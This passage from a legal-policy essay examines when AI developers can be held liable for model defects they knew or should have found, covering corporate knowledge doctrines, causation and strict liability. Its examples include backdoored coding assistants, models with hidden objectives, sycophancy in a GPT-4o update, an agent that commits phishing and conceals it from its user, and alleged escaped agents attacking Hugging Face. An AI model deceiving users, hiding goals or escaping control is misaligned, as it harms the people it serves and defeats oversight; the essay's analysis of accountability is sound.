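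A developer also cannot wait for proof of a defect before reporting it. The Commission urges firms to report if in doubt and not to wait until they are certain. It can set a low threshold partly because a report does little damage if the product turns out to be safe. The firm can deny in the report that the product is defective, and the Commission does not routinely publish reports before its staff have preliminarily found a hazard. A public warning about a sound model would do more harm than a report of this kind.

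Ten working days may be too short to investigate a model. AISI's team had the equivalent of seven and a half to ten working days for its five models, and that was not enough. A developer could reasonably ask for longer if it could show it was working on the problem throughout.

### Ambiguous, unpublished and unread findings

Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature that activates strongly whenever a model gives advice about pensions. An automatic labeller has named it "concealing information from someone", but the texts that activate it most include spy novels, descriptions of surprise parties and articles about hidden fees. The developer knows that the model represents something to do with secrecy when it gives pension advice, but not that it hides anything from customers.

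The developer could check the pension advice for missing facts, then weaken the feature by steering and see whether the model starts to mention fees it had left out. If the developer skips these checks, a court could treat it as knowing what they would have shown. If they would have shown nothing wrong, the alarming label should not help an injured person's case.

In a second case, a researcher employed by the developer trains a probe, finds that it detects reasoning about grading in ordinary customer conversations, and posts a graph in her team's chat channel. Nobody repeats the experiment, and she moves to another project. Under the Commission's approach, the developer has this information as soon as she does, because she can appreciate its significance. It makes no difference that she never published the result or told a manager.

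Her knowledge is limited, however. One unrepeated experiment may have picked up something other than grading, so the developer has received a warning that it should follow up. If she worked at a university instead, the developer would learn nothing until she published the result or contacted the company. An email to customer support might not reach anyone who understood it, but a careful developer would have a way to pass such messages to its researchers.

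The third case is a report that an automated auditor writes and nobody reads. An AI agent is neither an official nor an employee, so on a literal reading of section 1115.11 the developer has not received the information. The due care part of the rule still applies, because the developer could have read the report, just as a hospital could read the results of blood tests it ordered.

It is harder to decide what a developer knows when there are many reports. No company can have experts read every line of an audit as large as Anthropic's of Mythos 5.1. Letting software group the findings for people to review, as Anthropic did in its internal inspection, seems like reasonable care, provided that people also check a sample of what the software marks as unimportant. Leaving a report unread for a month would be much harder to excuse if the auditor had marked it as urgent.

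No one at the developer actually knew what the unread report contained, which can reduce what an injured person recovers. Many American states allow punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant, only if the defendant consciously disregarded a danger. Constructive knowledge would usually be enough for negligence but not for punitive damages in those states.

### Knowledge spread across a company

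Sometimes several employees each know part of the truth. The leading American case on this is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough withdrew more than that from a single teller by handing over several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank reported none of them until after it received a grand jury subpoena.

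Prosecutors had to prove that the bank had broken the rule wilfully. The trial judge told the jurors that if employee A knew one part of the reporting requirement, B another and C a third, "the bank knows them all." The bank objected that this would let a jury convict it merely for poor internal communication. The appeals court upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not escape responsibility just because no single employee had all of it. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review's online edition, explains that without this doctrine, managers could separate employees so that none of them knew enough to make the company guilty.

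To convict the bank, the jury had to find, in addition to collective knowledge, that an employee had acted wilfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. A former teller testified that a head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable but once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026) argue in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* that the appeals court seems to have relied on the head teller's conduct. That reading is a little awkward because the jury acquitted the head teller of aiding the offence.

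Other courts have been more sceptical of combining what different employees know. The government accused Science Applications International, a contractor that advised America's nuclear regulator, of falsely certifying that it had no conflicts of interest. The trial judge told jurors to pool everything the contractor's employees knew. The D.C. Circuit (2010) held that this was wrong under the False Claims Act, a fraud statute that can triple the damages. It objected to proving fraud with "loose constructive knowledge" assembled from pieces of information that innocent employees held separately.

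Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* instead criticises the law for applying one doctrine to all corporations, even though knowledge works differently in firms of different sizes and industries. Federal prosecutors also appear to be losing interest in the doctrine. Nyquist and colleagues, of the law firm Covington & Burling, report that a senior Justice Department official spoke in 2025 against holding companies liable for diffuse knowledge. They still advise companies not to appear to benefit from keeping employees apart, because courts are reluctant to protect firms that do so deliberately.

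A contractor might slip malicious examples into a coding assistant's training data. A data engineer notices that some of the examples contain an odd string of characters. An interpretability researcher on another team finds a feature that reacts strongly to the same string but doesn't know where the string came from. Neither has much reason to worry, but their findings together are good evidence of a backdoor. Under *Bank of New England*, the developer knows both facts. Whether it also knows what they imply is less clear, because nobody has drawn that conclusion.

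Someone suing for negligence may not need the collective knowledge doctrine, because they can argue that a careful developer would have had its data engineers and interpretability researchers share their findings. Bank of New England objected that the jury instruction allowed a conviction for a negligently poor communications network, which is what a plaintiff in a negligence case wants to prove. The doctrine matters more when a claim requires actual knowledge, as fraud usually does.

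### Wilful blindness

A company might also deliberately avoid learning the truth. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011) concerned a deep fryer whose outer surface stayed cool. SEB, a French company, held an American patent on the design. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. He did not find the patent, and Pentalpha began supplying fryers to an American retailer to sell under its own brand.

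SEB could win on the claim before the Court only if Pentalpha knew that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent. The Court held that wilful blindness would satisfy this requirement if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and deliberately acted to avoid learning of it. The Court could see no reason to withhold information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

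The Court distinguished willful blindness from two less serious states of mind: recklessness, in which a defendant knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead, and negligence, in which the defendant should have known of the risk but didn't. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, thought that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges should not broaden a statute by analogy. He added that the facts suggesting blindness often help to prove actual knowledge, since a judgment of probability often counts as knowledge in law.

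A developer that never inspects its model's internals may be negligent, but that alone does not make it wilfully blind, because it has no particular belief that the model is defective and not buying a tool is different from taking steps to avoid finding out. Even a developer that ignores a single alarm may not be wilfully blind, because a 7.5% chance is not a high probability. Ignoring the alarm would be closer to recklessness if the developer understood the danger.

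The answer changes as evidence accumulates. Suppose several independent checks lead a developer's safety team to believe that a model probably has a hidden objective, and an executive then either cancels the final test so that nobody can confirm it or hires an outside auditor and withholds the team's results. Withholding the results would closely resemble how Pentalpha withheld information from its lawyer, and a favourable report from that auditor would be poor evidence of innocence.

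### The GPT-4o update

The best-documented example of warning signs before a release is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

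OpenAI's GPT-4o update did well on the company's standard tests before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related problems, yet the release process included no test for it. OpenAI released the update anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

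The testers were experienced employees whose job was to notice such problems, so under the Commission's approach OpenAI had their information before release. But their observations were vague. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI's account therefore doesn't show that anyone there knew the update was dangerously sycophantic.

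The case for constructive knowledge is stronger. OpenAI knew that sycophancy was a risk, had just started rewarding users' approval, and had heard from experts that something was wrong. A short test for sycophancy would have taken little effort, and the AuditBench results suggest that it could have worked. A court would have to allow for hindsight, since testers probably have vague doubts about many updates that turn out well. But it is reasonable to expect a developer to find out what its testers mean before releasing an update to a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

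OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It also promised to block future releases because of qualitative warnings, even when its measurements looked good. Developers will need a similar policy for internal findings, which are often descriptions or feature labels that conflict with good test scores.

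### What the lawsuits allege

In November 2025, seven lawsuits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was excessively sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. These would be clearer warnings than OpenAI's own account describes, but no court has decided whether the allegations are true. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese summary of an Associated Press report. The plaintiffs' allegations concern GPT-4o's original release in May 2024, so OpenAI's admission about the April 2025 update does not confirm their claims.

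Later suits allege both constructive and actual knowledge. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints rely on whistleblowers and other internal critics to argue that OpenAI should be aware of its products' dangers, which is an allegation of constructive knowledge. In the same week, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents three other plaintiffs, accused OpenAI of "knowingly" exposing people to harm. To prove actual knowledge, it would need evidence of what particular people at the company understood, such as messages or test reports.

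Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response to a claim that ChatGPT encouraged a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. This argument would not fully answer a claim based on an internal defect, because a company can be ignorant of one user's plans and still know that its model tends to encourage violent people.

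California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of making deceptive claims about safety. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

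If employees saw evidence of an escape and disregarded it, California could argue that OpenAI actually knew. But if the evidence was in records that nobody checked, OpenAI's statement could be true, and the state would have to show that a company taking due care would have read those records.

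## How can an injured person prove that inspection would have found the defect?

A careless developer can still win a negligence suit, because the injured person has to prove that the carelessness caused the injury. If the carelessness was a failure to inspect, the injured person has to prove that the developer would have found this particular flaw and then acted in a way that prevented this injury.

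The usual standard of proof is a likelihood of more than 50%, according to a discussion of negligence claims against AI developers on Lawfare, a legal affairs site. The $2 million inspection in the invented example was worthwhile by Hand's formula, but it flags only 40% of the defective models that pass behavioural tests. If the developer skips it and a defective model hurts someone, the claim fails because the inspection would have had only a 40% chance of exposing the flaw.

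Even a much better tool might not be enough, because the developer would also have to confirm the defect and repair it. Suppose an inspection flags 80% of defective models, follow-up confirms the defect in 80% of those, and the repair prevents the injury 75% of the time. The chance that inspecting would have prevented the injury is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 48%.

A court that applied the test mechanically would let a developer skip a worthwhile inspection on every model and never pay for the consequences.

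### Getting past 50%

An average detection rate may be a poor estimate of the chance of finding a particular flaw. In AuditBench, an activation oracle usually exposed one model's selective scepticism about AI regulation, but no internal tool helped expose another model's favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. An injured person should therefore try to prove the detection rate for the kind of flaw that harmed them, in the kind of model that had it.

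Whether a second inspection would help depends on what the 40% measures. If a tool catches the same 40% of flaws every time, repeating the inspection would find nothing new. But if it has a 40% chance of catching any given flaw on each independent attempt, two attempts would catch the flaw 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), and the injured person could argue that a careful developer would have tried twice.

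Another approach is to combine the precautions the developer omitted. In a variation on the example, extra behavioural testing catches 30% of the remaining defects, internal inspection catches 40% of what is left, and both are worth their cost. Together they catch 58%, so a developer that skipped both could lose even though one that skipped only the internal inspection could win.

Proving that the developer would have acted on a finding should be easier. Few developers would tell a jury that they would have released a model they knew was dangerous, because saying so could expose them to punitive damages. A developer could more plausibly argue that it would have dismissed the alarm as false, since most alarms are. But if a careful developer would have investigated the alarm, the court should ask what that investigation would have shown.

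### Does opacity make the proof too hard?

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks negligence law places too heavy a burden on people injured by AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a 2024 summary of his research, he writes that a failure to take reasonable care is likely to be "extremely difficult to prove", because the injured person must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury.

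*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to steal people's identities with phishing emails, and it hides this from the user. Under current Rhode Island law, the victims would have to prove that the developer failed to take a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, which may be impossible. SB 358, a state bill that Weil helped design, would remove that requirement. The victims would instead have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended or could reasonably have foreseen it.

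In later work, which Ramakrishnan summarises, Weil links the difficulty to the opacity of AI models. If nobody can trace how a model produced a harmful answer, it is hard to show that more testing would have prevented it.

Scholars disagree about how serious this problem is. Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, reports that many of them think opacity will ordinarily make negligence and product defects infeasible to prove, though he criticises the case for strict liability they build on this. Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, regard the "black box" as a smaller challenge than choosing between uniform and varied liability rules. Ramakrishnan points out that courts judge human error without understanding the brain, and can likewise judge a developer by its policies and release decisions.

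That comparison is less reassuring when the claim is that the developer should have looked inside the model, because the court then has to consider what the developer would have found. But Weil's argument is also weaker in such a case. If a model is so opaque that no expert can say what an inspection would have shown, the developer may not have been careless to skip it. And when the tools are good enough that not using them was careless, an expert can often use them after the accident to show what the developer would have found.

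### When courts relax the proof

Ramakrishnan's main reply to Weil is that courts often make causation easier to prove when the ordinary rules would defeat a whole category of plausible claims. For example, someone injured by a product that carried no warning can rarely prove that they would have followed one. Courts have responded by presuming that the person would have followed an adequate warning. This "heeding presumption" lets a jury find causation on fairly weak evidence.

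In one of his examples, a sailor fell overboard, and his shipmates did not notice until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain decided not to search. It was far from clear that a search would have saved him, but in 1962 a federal appeals court held the defendant liable for full damages.

Ramakrishnan relies most on a medical precedent. In February 1989 a naval hospital pharmacy in Connecticut instructed Patricia Zuchowicz to take 1,600 milligrams of Danocrine a day, twice the maximum dose, and she did so for a month. In October doctors diagnosed primary pulmonary hypertension, a rare and fatal lung disease, and she died in 1991. The government admitted negligence but disputed causation. Too few people had ever taken such a high dose for any study to settle the matter. Her husband had to show that the drug caused the disease and that the overdose, rather than a normal dose,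 was responsible.

Calabresi (1998), in *Zuchowicz v. United States*, upheld an award of about $1 million. He reasoned that when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. The negligent party then has to produce evidence that it did not. Calabresi traced this approach to Cardozo's decision about a buggy driven without lights. The driver in that case could have rebutted the inference by showing that a full moon or bright street lamps made the missing lights an unlikely cause.

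On its face, the rule fits a developer that carelessly skips a backdoor scan and releases a model that is later attacked through a backdoor. Scanning is a sensible precaution because it makes such attacks less likely, so the developer would have to produce evidence that the scan would have missed this backdoor. The rule would not help someone injured by the same model's sycophancy, because a backdoor scan is not a precaution against that.

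There are reasons not to read the case too broadly. A lung specialist who had treated Zuchowicz also testified that the timing of her illness pointed to the overdose, and Calabresi said this direct evidence made the husband's case stronger than the general rule required. Ramakrishnan himself calls Calabresi's version of the rule especially favourable to plaintiffs. Older failure-to-inspect cases, such as the milk bottle case, required the injured person to show that the proposed test would have found the defect.

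The inference is also harder to draw when somebody has measured the risk. In the invented example, skipping the inspection raises the chance of releasing a model with a serious defect from 1.2% to 2%, or by a factor of about 1.67. The share of injuries that the inspection would have prevented is

1 − 1/1.67 = 40%.

Skipping the inspection accounts for more than half of the injuries only if it more than doubles the risk. A developer with trustworthy test results showing that its tool finds 40% of flaws therefore has evidence that inspection would probably have missed the defect. A developer that never tested the tool on planted flaws has no such evidence, and under Calabresi's rule, that uncertainty should count against the developer.

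Under the heeding presumption, a court presumes that a patient would have obeyed a warning. It could reasonably make a similar presumption that a developer would have acted on clear evidence of a serious flaw. But the injured person would still have to prove that inspection would have found the flaw, because the court has no similar reason to presume that an inspection tool works.

Courts are also more lenient about the injured person's proof when the defendant's fault is clear. Ramakrishnan quotes a later volume of the *Restatement* to that effect, and cites a 1970 California case against a hotel in which the court shifted the burden of proof partly because of the parties' relative culpability. These precedents should therefore help most against a developer that skipped a cheap, well-known check. They would help much less if the developer had decided not to pay for an experimental audit,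 because it would be unclear whether that decision was negligent.

### If the behaviour speaks for itself

Ramakrishnan also proposes a "malfunction doctrine" for negligence claims. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to kill himself, that behaviour alone would be enough evidence of carelessness for a jury to consider, though the jury could still find for the developer. The injured person would not need an expert to say what the developer did wrong.

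The idea comes from two existing rules. In many states, a clear product malfunction can be evidence of a defect. In negligence, *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself") lets jurors infer carelessness from the kind of accident that ordinarily results from it. Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction as either behaviour that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a human did it, or behaviour that violates a clear expectation of safety. He also mentions a stronger version, which would require the developer to prove that it was careful.

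This would spare some people the search for an expert, which Ramakrishnan expects to be hard. Many independent specialists used to work for the leading developers, and some probably still hold shares in them. Testing organisations also depend on developers for access to models.

The doctrine makes carelessness easier to prove, and Ramakrishnan assumes that the injured person can prove causation separately. But the inference behind the doctrine also helps prove part of causation. He argues that an egregious malfunction strongly suggests that the developer either knew of the risk and released the model anyway, or omitted a precaution that would have detected it. A jury that accepts this has largely decided that a proper inspection would have found the defect.

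That inference is reasonable for a chatbot that encourages suicide, because ordinary testing can often expose such behaviour. It is much weaker for a backdoor, which a careful developer might miss. The doctrine may not even apply to some internal defects, because insecure code from a backdoored assistant can look like an ordinary programming mistake, and a model that hides awkward trial results may seem to work perfectly.

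Evidence about a model's internals could still matter after an obvious malfunction. The developer might respond to the inference of a defect with a clean inspection report, and the injured person would then need to show that the inspection was too weak to be much evidence against a defect. The doctrine would let more people reach a jury without evidence about internals, but the developer could still introduce it.

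### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

Under the European Union's new product liability directive, an injured person generally doesn't have to prove what an inspection would have found. They must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. What an inspection would have found becomes relevant if the developer uses the development-risk defence, but then the developer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable. An inspection that catches 40% of such defects is too weak for an ordinary negligence claim, but it could be enough to undermine that defence.

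Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. A family could claim if a backdoor destroyed its photographs, but a company whose computers failed in the same attack would have to rely on another area of law, such as negligence.

Article 9 lets an injured person who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, such as inspection reports or training records. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence understandably if the cost is reasonable, so the developer might have to explain a file of activations as well as hand it over. The developer can request evidence in return, such as the rest of the user's conversations.

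Article 10 then sets out when a court must presume a defect or a causal link. The developer can rebut each presumption, though the directive does not specify how. The last column lists some possible ways to do so.

| What has been established | What the court presumes | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence as required | Defect | Other reliable evidence that the model was safe |
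| The model breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Proof that the breach did not make the model less safe |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | Proof that somebody else's software produced the behaviour |
| The model is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Proof that the flaw played no part in this incident |
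| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Evidence that the supposed defect or link does not exist |

The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal, but it goes further, because the court must presume a defect unless the developer rebuts it.

The presumption for excessive difficulty suits internal defects best. It applies when proof remains too hard even after disclosure, for example because of technical or scientific complexity. A developer could avoid it by giving the injured person's experts enough access and explanation to make proof manageable. The injured person must also show that a defect or causal link is "likely", a term the directive doesn't define. If it means more than 50%, the presumption adds little in countries where that is already the standard of proof, but would help more where judges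 normally expect something closer to certainty.

Suppose a man claims he stopped taking his heart medicine because a sycophantic chatbot praised the idea. The developer could rebut the causal link by using earlier messages to show that he had already stopped. It could also use steering to suppress the model's sycophancy and then replay the conversation. If the model still recommended stopping, sycophancy was probably not the cause, but the result would be evidence of another dangerous flaw.

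Proof of a careful inspection would not rebut a presumed defect on its own, because the issue is whether the defect existed. A clean result is some evidence that it did not, but only slight evidence if the inspection tools are weak. If a tool detects 40% of defects and raises a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no defect, a clean result would lower a 50% chance of a defect only to 40%.

### Inspecting the model after the accident

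If a developer has kept an exact copy of a model, an expert can carry out the inspection that the developer skipped, whereas nobody can inspect a ladder rung as it was before it broke. The expert can also recompute the model's activations by running the original conversation through it again, even if nobody recorded them at the time. This requires the software that ran the model and the full text of the conversation, including the system prompt and any hidden reasoning.

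A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, so a copy fits on an ordinary hard drive and costs little to keep. Since the directive can allow claims for up to ten years, a developer should keep retired models at least that long, along with the inspection tools it used or rejected.

If a developer deletes a model when it could expect a lawsuit, an American jury may be able to infer that the model would have hurt the developer's case. European law is less clear. Article 9 covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", which a deleted model no longer is, so a developer could argue that it has not failed to disclose anything. Courts should be reluctant to accept that argument from a developer that deleted the model after learning of the injury.

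Developers will resist handing over weights, since anyone with a copy could run the model or sell it. Article 9 requires courts to consider trade secrets when deciding what disclosure is proportionate, and allows them to order measures to keep the information confidential. American courts can also issue protective orders. An expert might work on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights, but the developer could then see which flaws the expert was looking for. The court could avoid that problem by giving a secure copy to a neutral specialist, if it could find one with no ties to the developer.

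In American federal courts, the judge also screens the expert's scientific methods under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. Calabresi lists the main factors: whether anyone can test the method and has done so, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, and whether specialists generally accept it. Judges apply these factors flexibly. In *Zuchowicz*, the experts could testify even though nobody had formally studied such high doses.

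A description from a natural language autoencoder might be hard to admit under *Daubert* if nobody knew how often such descriptions were wrong. Testing the tool on decoy models would provide an error rate. If an injured person's expert cannot show that a tool works well enough to use in court, the injured person will also struggle to argue that the developer should have relied on it before release.

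### Later tools and hindsight

Suppose a developer releases a model in 2027, and in 2030 an expert finds a hidden objective in its weights with a tool invented in 2029. If the weights are unchanged, this is good evidence that the objective was there at release. But to show that a reasonable inspection in 2027 would have found it, the expert would have to repeat the search with the tools available in 2027.

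Even with only the tools available before the accident, the expert has an unfair advantage over the developer, because the expert knows from the accident what to look for. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Filan (2024) asked Weil how juries could assess risks after an AI system had failed. Weil thought the way a system failed could help show what its developer should have known, but he warned against reading too much into it, because the developer didn't know beforehand that the system would fail in that way.

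A blind audit would reduce the problem. The court could have investigators examine the retired model alongside sound models and models with other flaws, without telling them which model caused the injury or what happened. They would have the tools, time and budget of a reasonable inspection in 2027. If 14 of 20 independent attempts found the flaw, the injured person would have direct evidence that an inspection would probably have found it. The result would still be uncertain, because a method that finds the flaw half the time would succeed in at least 14 of 20 attempts about 6% of the time.

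The investigators would also have to come from the right period. An AI agent from 2030 might be far more skilled than any available in 2027, and its training data might include news reports about the accident. A fair reconstruction would use an agent from 2027, so someone must have preserved that agent as well as the model.

The developer may have adopted the new tool after the accident. In American federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents an injured person from using that change to prove negligence or a defect, but a court may admit it to show that the precaution was feasible if the developer disputes that. Under the European directive, a product is not defective solely because a better one, including an update, comes out later. Neither rule necessarily excludes the results of running the new tool on the old model.

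## Which liability rule gives developers the best reason to look?

An injured person can use a developer's inspection reports to prove a claim. A developer that never inspects its models has no reports to hand over, so a liability rule can discourage the inspections it should encourage. Legal scholars have worried about this for decades, mostly in connection with toxic chemicals.

### Choosing ignorance

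In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner (1997) wrote that more than 80% of the chemicals on the market had no toxicity research behind them. She partly blamed the rules for proving causation. Someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical must produce scientific evidence that the chemical can cause such an illness, and usually only the manufacturer is in a good position to do that research. The injured person has no case without it, and a manufacturer that does the research and finds a hazard has paid for the evidence against itself. Wagner concluded that "it is only rational for manufacturers to choose ignorance."

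Careful testing gives a manufacturer little legal protection. Some states excuse a company that did state-of-the-art research, but others don't, and the injured person usually chooses where to sue. A company whose tests fall slightly short of the standard loses the defence, and the injured person can still use its bad test results against it.

Another legal scholar, Margaret Berger, made a similar argument the same year. Ramakrishnan cites her explanation of why a company can sensibly decide that testing its products and publishing the results would hurt it. Berger proposed making companies liable for failing to investigate and disclose risks, without requiring victims to prove that the product could cause their disease. Wagner (2004) later found the same problem in regulation, which rarely requires companies to assess the harm they may be doing and is often stricter for those that do.

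The argument fits some AI harms better than others. Wagner noted that ignorance protects a manufacturer less when an injury appears at once or has an obvious source. No one needs a laboratory study to explain a transcript in which a chatbot encourages suicide. But insecure code from a backdoored assistant looks like an ordinary bug, and perhaps only an inspection would connect it to the model's weights. Developers are therefore most tempted not to look for the flaws that internal inspection is most useful for finding.

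Ramakrishnan expects the problem to be especially serious for the most advanced AI. American regulators can order tests of chemicals and cars, but he sees no comparable regime for AI models, and society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do. He doesn't think developers act purely out of self-interest, and at least one, Anthropic, publishes unflattering findings about its models' internals in its system cards. But he thinks it would be unwise to assume that developers are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

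### What an inspection saves

The invented example from earlier shows how much the liability rule matters. The model has a 2% chance of containing a defect that would cause $500 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. An inspection costs $2.53 million and catches 40% of defects, which averts $4 million of the expected harm if the developer fixes whatever it finds. Suppose also that the tool always catches certain kinds of flaw and never catches others, so a court can tell which injuries an inspection would have prevented.

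| Rule | Expected liability without inspection | Expected liability with inspection | Saving | Worth $2.53 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays only for defects it actually knew about | $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| Developer pays for defects an inspection would have found | $4 million | $0 | $4 million | Yes |
| The same, but only 30% of valid claims succeed | $1.2 million | $0 | $1.2 million | No |
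| The same, with a presumption that raises success to 90% | $3.6 million | $0 | $3.6 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, and every valid claim succeeds | $10 million | $6 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, but only 30% of valid claims succeed | $3 million | $1.8 million | $1.2 million | No |

If a developer is liable only for defects it actually knows about, not looking is its cheapest choice. It would otherwise spend $2.53 million to avoid a liability it doesn't face, and it would become liable if it found a defect and failed to fix it.

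Constructive knowledge corrects this only if enough injured people can prove their cases. In the example, inspecting saves the developer money once about 63% of valid claims succeed. Below that, a developer that cares only about money will skip an inspection even though it would prevent more harm than it costs. Rules that ease the burden of proof therefore affect whether developers inspect before release, as well as who gets compensation afterwards.

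If every valid claim succeeds, strict liability gives the developer no more reason to run this inspection than constructive knowledge does, because the inspection saves $4 million under either rule. Strict liability has an advantage only if it makes claims easier to win, which it might, because claimants don't have to prove what an inspection would have found. Strict liability also affects whether developers invent better inspections.

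### The case for strict liability

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, notes that developers don't bear all the risks they create. If a model helps terrorists make a weapon, most of the harm falls on strangers. Economists usually recommend making whoever causes such harm pay for it. In Weil's view, a negligence rule does this badly, because courts would ask only whether a developer had followed well-established safety practices. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe, so a developer could follow every established practice and still release a dangerous model.

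A developer that pays for all the harm its models cause has a reason to look for precautions that nobody has established. Weil gives investment in interpretability research as one example. He adds that liability works even while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, because nobody has to settle that in advance. A developer that thinks its models are safe can release them and pay if it is wrong.

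His argument is strongest for companies that build inspection tools. Suppose a developer's researchers could invent a tool that catches 60% of defects instead of 40%. The new tool would save the developer another $2 million on each model under strict liability, but nothing under a constructive knowledge rule, because a developer that runs the older tool already owes nothing for the defects it fails to catch.

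The inventor of a new tool might even be worse off. It would know about the tool first, so a court could expect it to use the tool while excusing competitors that had never heard of it. If the inventor published the tool, competitors would come under the same standard of care, but they would benefit from the research without paying for it. Weil recognises that safety research has this problem under any liability rule, and suggests that governments support it with prizes, subsidies or research of their own.

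Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underestimates negligence law. A court can find a company negligent for selling a product at all, even if the company could not have made it safer. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. If courts treated AI models the same way, a developer that could not rule out a serious hidden objective would have to find a better way to look for one or delay the release.

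That is a good answer for models with a large remaining risk. It doesn't help much in the example, where the inspection leaves a 1.2% chance of a serious defect and a jury might well think the model's benefits justify releasing it. For ordinary improvements in inspection tools, Weil has the better argument.

Strict liability for AI also has support outside universities. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill that would impose it on developers of the most advanced models. Injured people could sue individually or in class actions, and developers could not use liability waivers or forced arbitration to avoid these suits. The bill would also void contracts that make others cover a developer's liability, so developers would still have a reason to make their models safe.

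### When the damage exceeds what a developer owns

In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a $200 billion catastrophe, which is more than it could pay for. It can choose a basic safety programme that costs $10 million and leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, an advanced one that costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% chance, or a comprehensive one that costs $200 million and leaves a 0.1% chance. He argues that negligence gives the developer a better incentive than strict liability, because a careful developer might escape liability altogether.

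His figures only partly support him. The table adds the cost of each programme to the expected liability, which cannot exceed the developer's $5 billion. The last column uses the full $200 billion instead.

| Programme | Strict liability | Negligence, if the advanced programme is enough | Negligence, if only the comprehensive programme is enough | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
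| Advanced | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Neither strict liability nor negligence leads the developer to take enough care. Under strict liability, it picks the basic programme. Under negligence, it picks the advanced one if the court will accept that as reasonable care. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, which is best for society, the developer does better to spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy.

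Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its executives that good testing may save the company from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer cannot make that argument, so executives and programmers may take more of the decisions themselves. He also worries that a developer that has already caused a disaster and expects to go bankrupt might take even greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, since it has little left to lose.

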